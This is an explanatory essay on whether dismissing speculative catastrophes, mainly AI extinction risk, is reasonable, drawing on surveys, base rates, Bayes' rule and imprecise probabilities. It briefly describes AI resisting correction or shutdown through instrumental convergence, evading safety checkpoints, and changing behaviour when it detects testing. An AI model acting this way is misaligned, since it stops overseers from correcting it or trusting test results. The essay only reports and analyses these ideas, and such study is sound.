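# Ignoring Speculative Catastrophic Risks: Error of Reasoning or Sound Response to Uncertainty?

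## What it means to ignore a speculative catastrophe

A speculative catastrophic risk is a possible vast disaster that has no precedent, so the case for expecting it rests mainly on argument. The best-known example is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or take control of the future away from humans. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers think that ignoring such risks is a mistake in reasoning, while others think it is the sensible way to treat claims that nobody can check.

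Suppose two well-read people hear on the same radio programme that AI may kill everyone. One gives up a job in accountancy and retrains to work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems under human control. The other shrugs and carries on as before. Their behaviour alone doesn't show whether either of them is reasoning badly. The accountant may have weighed the case carefully or just been frightened, and the other person's shrug could reflect at least four different states of mind, some of them reasonable.

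A danger can be speculative, catastrophic or distant without being the others, though people often use the three labels together. A new food additive with inconclusive safety tests poses a speculative danger, but hardly a catastrophic one. An influenza pandemic like that of 1918 would be a catastrophe with a well-documented precedent. The slow brightening of the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so, a catastrophic and very distant danger about which astronomers have little disagreement.

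A common reason for not worrying about AI has been that the danger seems far off. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, was too far away to be worth worrying about. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that in September 2026 a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Someone may still think AGI is a century off, and may be right, but they have to argue for it, because some people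 now warn of a catastrophe within ten years.

### The argument about AI

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning step by step. AI systems are becoming more capable, and if they start to improve themselves, they may quickly surpass human ability. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a system may end up with goals that differ from theirs. Whatever its goals, it can usually pursue them better by staying switched on, keeping those goals intact and gathering resources. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Such a system would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and if it were far more capable than people, it might succeed. This outcome, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them, is called loss of control. The system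 would not have to be malicious. As Rendall and colleagues stress, it could harm people as a by-product, for instance by using up resources they need. Extinction is the worst case of an existential risk, a term that also covers any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Four kinds of ignoring

Someone who ignores a predicted catastrophe may never have considered the claim. Nobody can examine every disaster that somebody predicts, so this is usually blameless, but it looks worse when the question falls within a person's own work. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and the least concerned people were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may have been unconcerned because they had not looked into the subject, or they may not have looked because it seemed unpromising, and a survey taken at one moment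 can't separate the two. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are rough.

Dismissing in belief, by contrast, means holding that the danger is too unlikely to need further thought, and a person can reach that view by thinking. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, is an example. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reconstruct his reasoning from a podcast interview: capability will arrive gradually, countermeasures have followed every earlier breakthrough, and people will have AI assistants that screen out manipulative AI much as a spam filter screens email. Those premises may be false, but they are relevant to how likely the danger is. A worse way to reach the same belief is to infer "it won't happen" from "I can't picture it". The political scientist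 James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues take him to be discounting the threat on that ground, and reply that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. They are right that being hard to conceive of doesn't make a threat unlikely. But Fearon's question still has some force, because if nobody can describe the threat, a confident high estimate of its probability is as hard to justify as a confident low one.

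Dismissing a danger in action means doing nothing about it, whatever probability one gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes pessimism, which concerns the probabilities a person assigns, from cautiousness, which concerns the choices they make. The probability someone assigns doesn't by itself settle whether doing nothing is reasonable. Someone could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in twenty and still do nothing because they have found nothing useful to do, and that may be reasonable. But someone who thinks an aeroplane's engine is probably sound, and still has a real doubt, is reckless to let the plane take off, even if the engine turns out to be fine.

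Finally, a person may accept that the danger is real but rank it below other problems. People often combine this ranking with doubt about the danger itself. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and added that dwelling on it draws attention away from what matters now. Either claim could be true even if the other were false. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms and found little. For example, California's governor signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. Their finding concerns public attention, which can grow, but the accountant's working life is limited. The accountant therefore has to rank problems, and an argument for working on malaria or algorithmic bias instead has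 to be judged on its merits.

### Credence, expected value and base rates

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is slightly more likely than not has a credence in rain a little above 0.5. A credence doesn't require statistics, so people can form one about an unprecedented event, but this also makes credences easy to abuse. When nobody knows the probabilities, one way to decide, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *risk and ignorance*, is to name a precise figure anyway and have low confidence in it.

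Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Econlib, an economics website, has the example of a quarry owner with a 75% chance of making $1,000 in a year and a 25% chance of losing $1,000:

0.75 × $1,000 + 0.25 × (−$1,000) = $500

A hundred quarries that pool their takings can expect about $500 each, even though no single quarry ever earns that amount. The same expected-value calculation turns small probabilities of extinction into enormous losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths. But humanity has only one planet and cannot pool its risk with others, so it is debatable how much this calculation should guide decisions about extinction.

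Both the sum and the credence depend on where the probabilities come from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the distinction that most later writers use. He used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for situations too nearly unique to belong to any such group. A champagne maker who cannot tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will, faces risk and adds the loss to the price. Deciding whether to enlarge a factory involves uncertainty, because the manufacturer has few similar cases to count and must rely on judgment.

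When comparable past cases exist, they yield a base rate, which is how often an event has happened among them. An insurer who cannot tell whether a given house will burn this year can still count how many similar houses burned in earlier years. The set of cases chosen as comparable is the reference class, and a bad choice makes the base rate misleading. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* gives the example of American soldiers in the Philippines, who had a lower death rate than the population of the United States. It would be wrong to conclude that the Philippines was the healthier place, because the population at home included infants and the old.

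There are no past cases of machines more capable than people. Knight thought that one can always form a class by loosening what counts as similar, but here the result depends on how one loosens it. The class of new technologies is reassuring because humanity has survived every one, while the class of meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one includes humans and gorillas, which human activity has endangered.

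Knight gives little support for ignoring risks that lack a measured probability. He wrote that for a single instance taken by itself, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person must still form an estimate and act on it. He qualified this by noting that sensible people seldom treat a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision puts a whole fortune or a life at stake. Extinction fits that exception well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also notes that known probabilities hardly exist outside textbook dice and coins. Almost every real decision is therefore made under uncertainty, and a rule of ignoring unmeasured risks would leave very little to consider.

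Uncertainty comes in degrees. Engineers can be fairly sure how often a familiar component fails and much less sure about a new type. With AI, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on which outcomes are possible, which is called deep uncertainty. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Field reports that LeCun thinks it is effectively zero.

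### The case on each side

People who take the danger seriously can argue from modest premises. Alex Flint's essay "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists" (2021), which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises, uses four: highly capable AI is likely this century; rapid shifts in power have historically carried existential danger; companies that deploy AI for profit and without coordination add to the risk; and prudence calls for precaution. These premises do not depend on how a machine would seize control. A further argument is that people learn from the first accident with most dangers, but here the first accident could cause extinction and leave no one to learn from it. On this view, people who dismiss the danger for lack of proof are waiting for evidence that could only come too late.

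The case for ignoring speculative catastrophes starts from how easy it is to argue for them. A clever person can string plausible steps together to reach almost any disaster, and there is no experience to correct a wrong step. When specialists looking at the same machines put the risk at 99% and at zero, their estimates seem to reflect temperament more than the world. Effort spent on such claims could go instead to problems of known size with tested remedies. A catastrophe would also require several steps. People would first have to build the dangerous system, then give it resources and access to weapons, and they could stop at any of those points. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues answer that the later checkpoints give little protection, since a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would by definition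 be good at getting round them. That seems correct, but it follows from the definition and doesn't show that such a system is coming. How much protection the earlier checkpoints give depends on whether competing companies and governments would really stop.

The two sides disagree mostly about what causes what and what will happen, rather than about whether extinction would be bad. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI, then compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk to find the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. Of these, 40% were about causes, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the arguments they give on air may not be what motivates them. But if the pattern holds more widely, the accountant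 and the person who shrugged probably care about much the same things and expect different futures.

### Three tests

Nobody can yet check whether it is right to ignore a speculative catastrophe, but we can check the reasoning for ignoring it. One test is whether the same reasoning would have led people to dismiss dangers that proved real. "Nothing like this has ever happened" does badly on this test because it would have ruled out every kind of disaster before the first one happened, and "I can't conceive of it" would have ruled out viruses before they were discovered.

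The reasoning must also pass the opposite test, which is whether it would have led people to accept false alarms. A false alarm here is a warning of serious harm that proved unfounded, as distinct from a harm that people averted by acting. "If everyone might die, any chance at all is enough" fails this test, since it would have required believers to accept every prophecy of the end of the world. Doing better on one test tends to mean doing worse on the other, and no rule for judging uncertain warnings will pass both perfectly. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, scientists guard hardest against announcing an effect that isn't there, which makes sense for building up reliable knowledge. When an aeroplane engine may be faulty, the priority is to avoid missing a real fault, because a delayed flight does far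 less harm than a crash. People disagree about which of these cases AI more closely resembles, partly because it is so hard to say what would be lost by delay.

The remaining test is whether the reasoning responds to new evidence. Time and research can correct forecasts and causal claims, so people who disagree mainly about those should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. Someone who dismissed the risk from AI as too distant should have reconsidered at least a little as the expected dates drew closer. Someone who believes in the risk can fail this test just as easily. Some AI systems can now often detect when researchers are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which is a reason to trust good test results less. But a person who counts every bad result as proof of danger and every good one as proof of concealment is no longer learning from the tests.

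## Does uncertainty make a danger less likely?

Nobody knows what advanced AI will do to the world. In a 2023 blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen took this uncertainty as a reason not to be very impressed by predictions of extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that this reasoning was a fallacy.

Cowen wrote that most Americans alive today have never lived through radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring it. He mainly compared AI to the printing press. Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what printing would lead to. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible and also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, yet, he argued, anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. Early humans could have made an equally frightening case against fire. Cowen concluded that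 nobody can predict the medium- or long-term effects of such technologies, however closely they have studied them.

Cowen then argued that clever people talk themselves into expecting disaster anyway because destroying things is easier than creating them, and easier to imagine. A story of destruction needs only a "boom", while nobody can spell out beforehand how the many parts of a good future will fit together. So the longer people reason about the future from scratch, the gloomier they become and the more they overrate their ability to predict it. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction through AI, as a distant possibility. He still favoured work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and had funded some of it, but he thought society should "take the plunge" with AI.

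Cowen's point about stories is good, because a vivid disaster is easier to describe than a century of coping with problems as they arise. But if destruction is easier than creation, that is also a reason to think destruction more likely. And long scrutiny can make people gloomier for good reasons, as when an engineer finds more cracks in a bridge after a week of inspection than after an hour. Cowen offered no evidence about which of these explains the pessimism over AI.

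The history is also weaker support than it looks. People can fail to foresee the details of a change and still foresee its direction. A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can predict who will win. Likewise, many people who worry about AI claim only that humans would probably lose a contest with machines far more capable than themselves. They may be wrong to expect such machines or such a contest, but the fact that people in Gutenberg's time didn't foresee the long-term effects of printing doesn't show that they are.

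### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution), Alexander calls it a fallacy to reason from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". Suppose astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. We wouldn't know what it would do, and that uncertainty wouldn't reassure anyone.

Alexander admitted he had trouble working out the best version of Cowen's argument, so he considered three. Cowen might have meant that things very rarely kill off humanity, and that uncertain arguments are too weak to move anyone far from that low base rate. He might have meant that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes and so deserves only a small share of the probability. Or he might have been assuming that an unproved danger has a probability of zero. Alexander rejected all three. He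 put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, but said Cowen's reasoning would be bad even if AI never did any harm.

Alexander's starship example refutes the idea that an unknown thing is a safe thing. But the ship is frightening partly because we would know that its builders can cross the space between stars and are therefore far more powerful than we are. A faint radio signal that nobody could explain would be just as mysterious, but it wouldn't alarm most people. Ignorance alone doesn't make something dangerous either, so Alexander also needs to argue that advanced AI is more like the ship than the signal.

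### What Cowen may have meant

Much of Cowen's post makes better sense as a claim about how a society should act when it cannot predict what will happen than as a prediction that everything will be fine, which he never made. He imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land, and answered that nobody has the option of staying on the ground. He argued that the long calm Americans have enjoyed is ending whatever they do about AI, so they should ask whether they will at least get something in return for the upheaval. Two months later, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he shared a summary of his views that again included a political complaint, that people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state because of a risk that is far from certain.

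This is a comparison of options, and it could be right even if extinction were fairly likely, but it depends on forecasts. Cowen expected AI to bring immense benefits and to help with other existential risks. He also thought that no international agreement was available, and that if America waited, the world would get a more Chinese version of the same problem. Those are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, which he had just said nobody is good at making. A strict agnostic would have to call the benefits distant possibilities too.

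Cowen also appealed in passing to Karl Popper and Friedrich Hayek. Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge shapes it and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Hayek argued that people can predict general patterns in something as complex as an economy, but not particular events, because the relevant knowledge is spread among millions of individuals.

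These are equally good reasons to distrust a detailed timetable for an AI takeover and a detailed plan for governing AI. But Hayek allowed predictions of patterns, and "the weaker party tends to lose control to a much more capable one" is such a prediction, though it may still be false. Popper advised reformers to make small changes and correct the mistakes as they appeared. That worked tolerably well for printing because societies survived its harms and could respond to them. With a technology that might kill everyone, a follower of Popper could easily conclude that AI companies should take smaller steps.

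More recently, Cowen has asked people who worry about AI to turn their fears into predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that most of the investment advice he had received from such people was optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and had paid off well. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful before it becomes fatal will own much the same shares as an enthusiast, and nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. Share prices are therefore a poor test of whether AI will stay under control, although they can test whether it is becoming more useful.

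### Which past cases count?

The most promising argument Alexander considered on Cowen's behalf is the low base rate. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* includes a blunt version: the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the threat from technology should start from zero.

Zero is too low even for someone who accepts the comparison with earlier technologies. A hundred dry days don't rule out rain tomorrow. One standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record. If an event has happened k times in n cases, the rule puts its chance of happening in the next case at

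(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Alexander put the number of major inventions since agriculture at about a hundred, none of which killed everyone. The rule then gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will. It assumes that every possible rate was equally likely at the outset, which is debatable, so the 1% is only an illustration. The inventions are also a biased sample, because if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count them.

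Alexander then picked a different reference class. He wrote that a more intelligent human species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time. For twelve cases out of twelve, the same rule gives a probability of 13/14, or about 93%.

The fossil record is less clear-cut than that. Earlier and later species sometimes coexisted for very long periods, changes in climate may have killed off some of them, and *Homo sapiens* interbred with Neanderthals as well as replacing them. Also, none of these species designed its successor, so none could choose its successor's aims. But Alexander wasn't claiming that the true figure was 100%. Users of the online forum LessWrong call this trading of base rates "reference class tennis", and he agreed with them that it is better avoided.

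Which of the two classes gives the better base rate depends on why the past cases turned out as they did, and largely on how AI systems will behave. A printing press has no aims of its own, and people who object to what it prints can switch it off. If advanced AI remains a tool in that sense, past inventions are a good guide. If it pursues goals by itself and can outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, the comparison with successor species becomes more relevant, despite its flaws.

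The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks that people who can't settle such questions should avoid betting everything on one answer. In *X-Risk Agnosticism* he recommends spreading credence across several ways of estimating the danger, some reassuring and some grim. Suppose someone gives 90% of the weight to the record of inventions and 10% to the record of successor species:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93% ≈ 10%

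Giving the species comparison only 1% of the weight still produces an estimate of about 2%, twice what the inventions alone would give. A model that gives a high risk can therefore raise the total considerably even if it is probably wrong. Chappell regards anything from about 0.1% to 5% as a reasonable estimate for a global existential catastrophe this century from any cause, and he leans towards 1%, though he admits the figures are basically made up. His method has no rule for which models to include or how much weight to give each, and a pessimist could always think of another one to add.

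A post by Ben Garfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum helps to explain why estimates of the risk from AI vary so much. Climate researchers have models they can check and a record of past temperature changes. People who study the risk from AI rely mostly on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of present systems, which may differ greatly from later ones. Suppose people give each possible catastrophe a 10% chance when they first hear of it, and a clear analysis would make them less worried nine times out of ten. They will soon stop worrying about most of the dangers that are easy to analyse, while those that are hard to analyse will stay near the top of the list.

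On this account, AI may rank so high mainly because it is hard to think about. Garfinkel didn't conclude that it should rank lower, since a clear view of AI might turn out to be alarming, and greater concern can be coherent until someone has one. He also noticed that some people seem to start near a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone and ask what would look different if it weren't going to, while others, including him, start low and wait for arguments to raise their estimate. Weak evidence leaves both groups close to where they started, so uncertainty gives someone who began at 50% no reason to move down to 1%.

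### Dividing up the possibilities

Someone can also make extinction look unlikely by listing many futures and treating them all as equally probable. If the list has two entries, "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out", each gets a probability of 1/2. If it has ninety-nine kinds of survival and one of extinction, extinction gets 1/100, even though nothing about AI has changed. A pessimist can instead list ninety-nine ways to die out and one way to survive, and arrive at a 99/100 probability of extinction.

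Alexander made fun of this by listing things the aliens might want, such as uranium, converts to their religion or a chance to colonise Venus. By imagining enough of these, he could get the chance of their killing everyone below 0.5%. Cowen's remark that all futures are distant invites the same mistake. The probability of extinction is the sum over all the stories that end that way, including those nobody has thought of, so it can be high even though, as Cowen rightly said, any detailed story in which AI kills everyone is very unlikely. Similarly, somebody may be almost certain to win a lottery in which each ticket has a tiny chance.

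Alexander made a version of the error himself when he wrote that someone with total uncertainty about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Complete ignorance is no more a reason to choose 50% than to choose zero. Suppose that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, plonk or frumious, and we know nothing more. His rule gives each of the three statements a probability of 50%, for a total of 150%, when the probabilities must add up to 100%.

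The same issue came up over Chappell's later piece, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (January 2026), which argues that anyone reasonably uncertain should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. A commenter objected that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so the chance for any single decade is far below 1%. This treats decades like the entries on the list of futures. Chappell answered that a decade that follows startling progress, and in which some experts expect much more, should get a higher probability than an arbitrary one. He is surely right, but his answer doesn't establish how much higher. His 1% is also only the chance that superintelligence arrives. If it then had a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity, the overall chance of that catastrophe would be one in a thousand.

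More careful lists don't solve the problem, as a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen shows. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. How likely is it that the next cube will have a side of half a metre or less? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If all volumes are equally likely, it is 1/8. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a rational credence shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents a situation, and that the usual approach of assigning single probabilities does badly by this standard.

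### When silence is evidence

People often dismiss a danger by saying that there is no evidence for it. Whether this is a good reason depends on how likely we would be to have evidence by now if the danger were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence, makes this exact. Write D for "the danger is real" and S for "no warning signs so far":

P(D given S) = P(D) × P(S given D) / [P(D) × P(S given D) + P(not D) × P(S given not D)]

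Take someone who starts with a 10% credence in the danger, and assume that a harmless technology would never produce warning signs. If a real danger would have stayed silent this long 90% of the time, then silence changes very little:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.09 / 0.99 ≈ 9.1%

If a real danger would have stayed silent only 20% of the time, the same silence is much more reassuring:

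(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

If nobody has looked for warning signs, or nobody could have noticed them, a lack of reports is just as likely whether or not the danger is real, so the credence stays at 10%. Alexander was complaining about people who ignore this, as some doctors did when they gave early reassurances about Covid-19. But "no evidence" is sometimes informative. His example was a drug that nobody has shown to cure cancer, which probably doesn't cure it because most things don't.

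The formula also shows the problem with a base rate of exactly zero. If P(D) is zero, the numerator is zero whatever the evidence, so no discovery could change the answer.

People disagree about how much warning to expect before AI becomes dangerous. If the danger grows gradually with ability, weaker systems should show milder forms of it, so good behaviour from them should lower credence in the danger a lot. If the danger appears only once a system can outwit its overseers, good behaviour from weaker systems should lower that credence much less. And if a system does misbehave in the way that worried people predicted, a lack of warning signs can no longer be cited as evidence against the danger.

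### Can such estimates justify a policy?

Governments, unlike individuals deciding what to believe, have to justify their actions to people who disagree. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI can't provide that justification. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, and that all three are missing for extinction from AI.

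Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is perfect. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it counts, which is good enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

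Theory can sometimes make up for a missing historical record, as it does with asteroids. No large asteroid has struck during recorded history, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Researchers can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate roughly how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computation a machine would need to match a human brain, but those estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

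That leaves judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ enormously. A good record on other questions is little reason to trust a forecaster on this one. If someone who had called several elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Even from a long record, we could learn almost nothing about whether a forecaster habitually overestimates very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because many people become AI researchers believing that AI can change the world and then work among others who believe the same.

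Their conclusion comes from the liberal political principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that wants to stop companies releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify must give those who lose out a better reason than a forecaster's hunch. They still want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would be helpful "even if the risk is negligible".

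This is a strong argument about justification. Numbers can make a guess look like a measurement, and an official who cites a 10% risk of extinction should be able to say where the 10% came from. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others see who predicts AI progress accurately. That is true, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of AI progress. They object to treating accuracy in those forecasts as a qualification for forecasting extinction.

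However, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low, as a reader pointed out in a comment beneath their essay. Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as if they could. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. They discuss why estimates might be too high and set aside why they might be too low, because they hold that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for deciding when a government can use force, but it has no bearing on how likely the danger is. It also ignores the fact that a company that builds a dangerous system exposes everyone to it, including people who could reasonably reject the company's belief that it is safe.

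The reader also asked why policies have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, rather than if it is high. Most precautions become more valuable as the danger grows, so one that is worth taking when there is no danger is worth taking at any level of danger. This means that only measures we would want anyway pass the test. Under this test, nobody would buy a smoke alarm, because it is useless in a house that will never burn.

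Another commenter points out a problem with using these estimates to decide policy, which is that estimates for AI usually include a guess about how companies and governments will respond. Someone who says 1% because they expect strict regulation has given no reason to think regulation is unnecessary. Similarly, the chance that an asteroid will wipe us out may be low partly because we would try to deflect it, but that would be an absurd reason not to try.

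### A range instead of a number

If any single probability looks arbitrary, one option is to use more than one. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people can't always put a number on an argument's probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Many philosophers now represent this kind of uncertainty with an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities. For example, a person might think the evidence about AI is compatible with any probability of catastrophe from 1% to 50%, and decline to choose one.

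Such a person can still learn from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the standard method, which is to update each probability in the set separately. In the case where a real danger would have shown no sign only 20% of the time, seeing no sign lowers the 1% to about 0.2% and the 50% to about 17%, so the whole range moves down.

A very wide range of credences can make learning impossible, though. If someone's range runs from 0 to 1, it will still do so after any ordinary evidence, because some of the probabilities in the set are so close to 0 or 1 that the evidence barely moves them. Someone this radically agnostic would never change their view in response to anything AI systems did. Bradley argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids this problem, but people who use them have to begin by ruling out some probabilities.

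New information can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, so your credence in heads is exactly 1/2. You have no idea whether some unrelated claim is true, so your credence in it runs from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both answers tells you that either the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or it landed tails and the claim is false. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and on the standard method your credence in heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. It seems odd that truthful information would leave you knowing less about the coin.

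The philosopher Adam Elga objects that imprecise credences can also lead people to turn down free money. Imagine one bet that wins $15 if a claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and a second bet with the payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But a person whose range of probabilities for the claim is wide enough can find each bet unattractive on some of those probabilities, and many decision rules would let them refuse both, one after the other. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not made his case, and the dispute continues.

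For a danger like AI, the practical use of a range of probabilities is to separate easy decisions from hard ones. Take Chappell's 0.1% to 5%, and suppose that a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of whatever we value and that some precaution would certainly prevent it. If the precaution would use up half a unit, it is worth taking at every probability in the range. If it would use up 100 units, it isn't worth taking at any of them. If it would use up 10 units, it is worth taking above 1% but not below, so the range doesn't settle the decision. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule that would permit either choice here, because each is best at some probability in the range. In his doctoral thesis, Bradley compares this rule with an even more permissive one, applies such methods to climate policy, and concludes that decisions under uncertainty this severe are inevitably difficult.

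So in the hard cases, a person with this range may be entitled to refuse the precaution. But they can't justify refusing by saying the danger is only 0.1%, because they accept that it might be 5%. Someone who wants to impose the precaution on everyone else can't treat the 5% as established either.

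## How far to discount an argument nobody can check

Most people who hear the argument that AI could destroy humanity can neither refute it nor check its steps. The best defence of refusing to believe in the danger is that an argument they can't fault often shouldn't change their minds, because clever people can make a good case for almost anything.

Scott Alexander made this point in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised history of the ancient world and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. He couldn't answer their arguments either, but they contradicted one another, so at least some had to be wrong. He decided that he was gullible about ancient history and accepted what archaeology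 professors believed.

Bayes' rule supports him. Suppose someone gives a strange claim a 2% chance of being true, and would meet an argument they couldn't answer for 90% of the true claims of this kind. If they would also meet one for 90% of the false claims, then hearing such an argument tells them nothing, and they should stay at 2%. If they would meet one for only 30% of the false claims, their credence should rise:

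(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.018 / 0.312 ≈ 5.8%

This is a reason to keep one's earlier credence, not to lower it to zero. Alexander wrote that he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that someone with a new theory of the Bronze Age was right, but his reasoning doesn't justify that. The person in the example still has a credence of 2%. The rule also leads people to keep whatever their circle already believes. As Alexander noticed, "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird only to people who grew up among believers in astrology, and they would be following his rule if they ignored the claim.

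It also helps to have a consensus to defer to. Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, while prominent AI researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction range from near 0% to near 100%. Someone who defers to them will arrive at an estimate somewhere in between, and certainly not zero. Alexander kept his rule mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knew little about. He was glad that some people don't follow it, because only they can discover that a universal belief is false. He evidently doesn't apply it to AI, given his high estimate of the danger.

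### Which arguments people hear

A false claim is more likely to have good arguments behind it when many able people have worked on them. Some forecasters who take the danger from AI seriously distrust the highest estimates for this reason. A fairly small group has spent years improving the case for danger. People who think the case is nonsense usually move on to something else rather than spend years on a careful refutation. The case against therefore stays rough, while proponents have an answer ready for every common objection.

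Religious debate works in much the same way. Christianity has more full-time defenders than full-time critics, so a casual doubter will probably lose an argument with a professional defender. Finding that one side is clearly winning the argument is therefore weaker evidence for that side than it seems. This doesn't show that Christianity is false, since biologists have equally well-practised answers to creationists, and the biologists are right.

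Persuading people one at a time makes this worse. Each newcomer raises a different objection and loses to someone who has heard it before, and nobody considers how strong the objections are together. Friends also influence what people believe. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often become more worried about AI. They may have learned something there or adopted their friends' views.

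The concepts in an argument can also be too crude for the cases it is applied to. In theory, a tax on the value of land does no economic harm, because nobody can respond to it by making less land. But somebody has to work out what each plot would be worth without the building on it, a step the argument leaves out. Much of the early thinking about AI risk was about a perfect reasoner with one fixed goal. Today's systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, and it isn't obvious which of the old worries apply to them.

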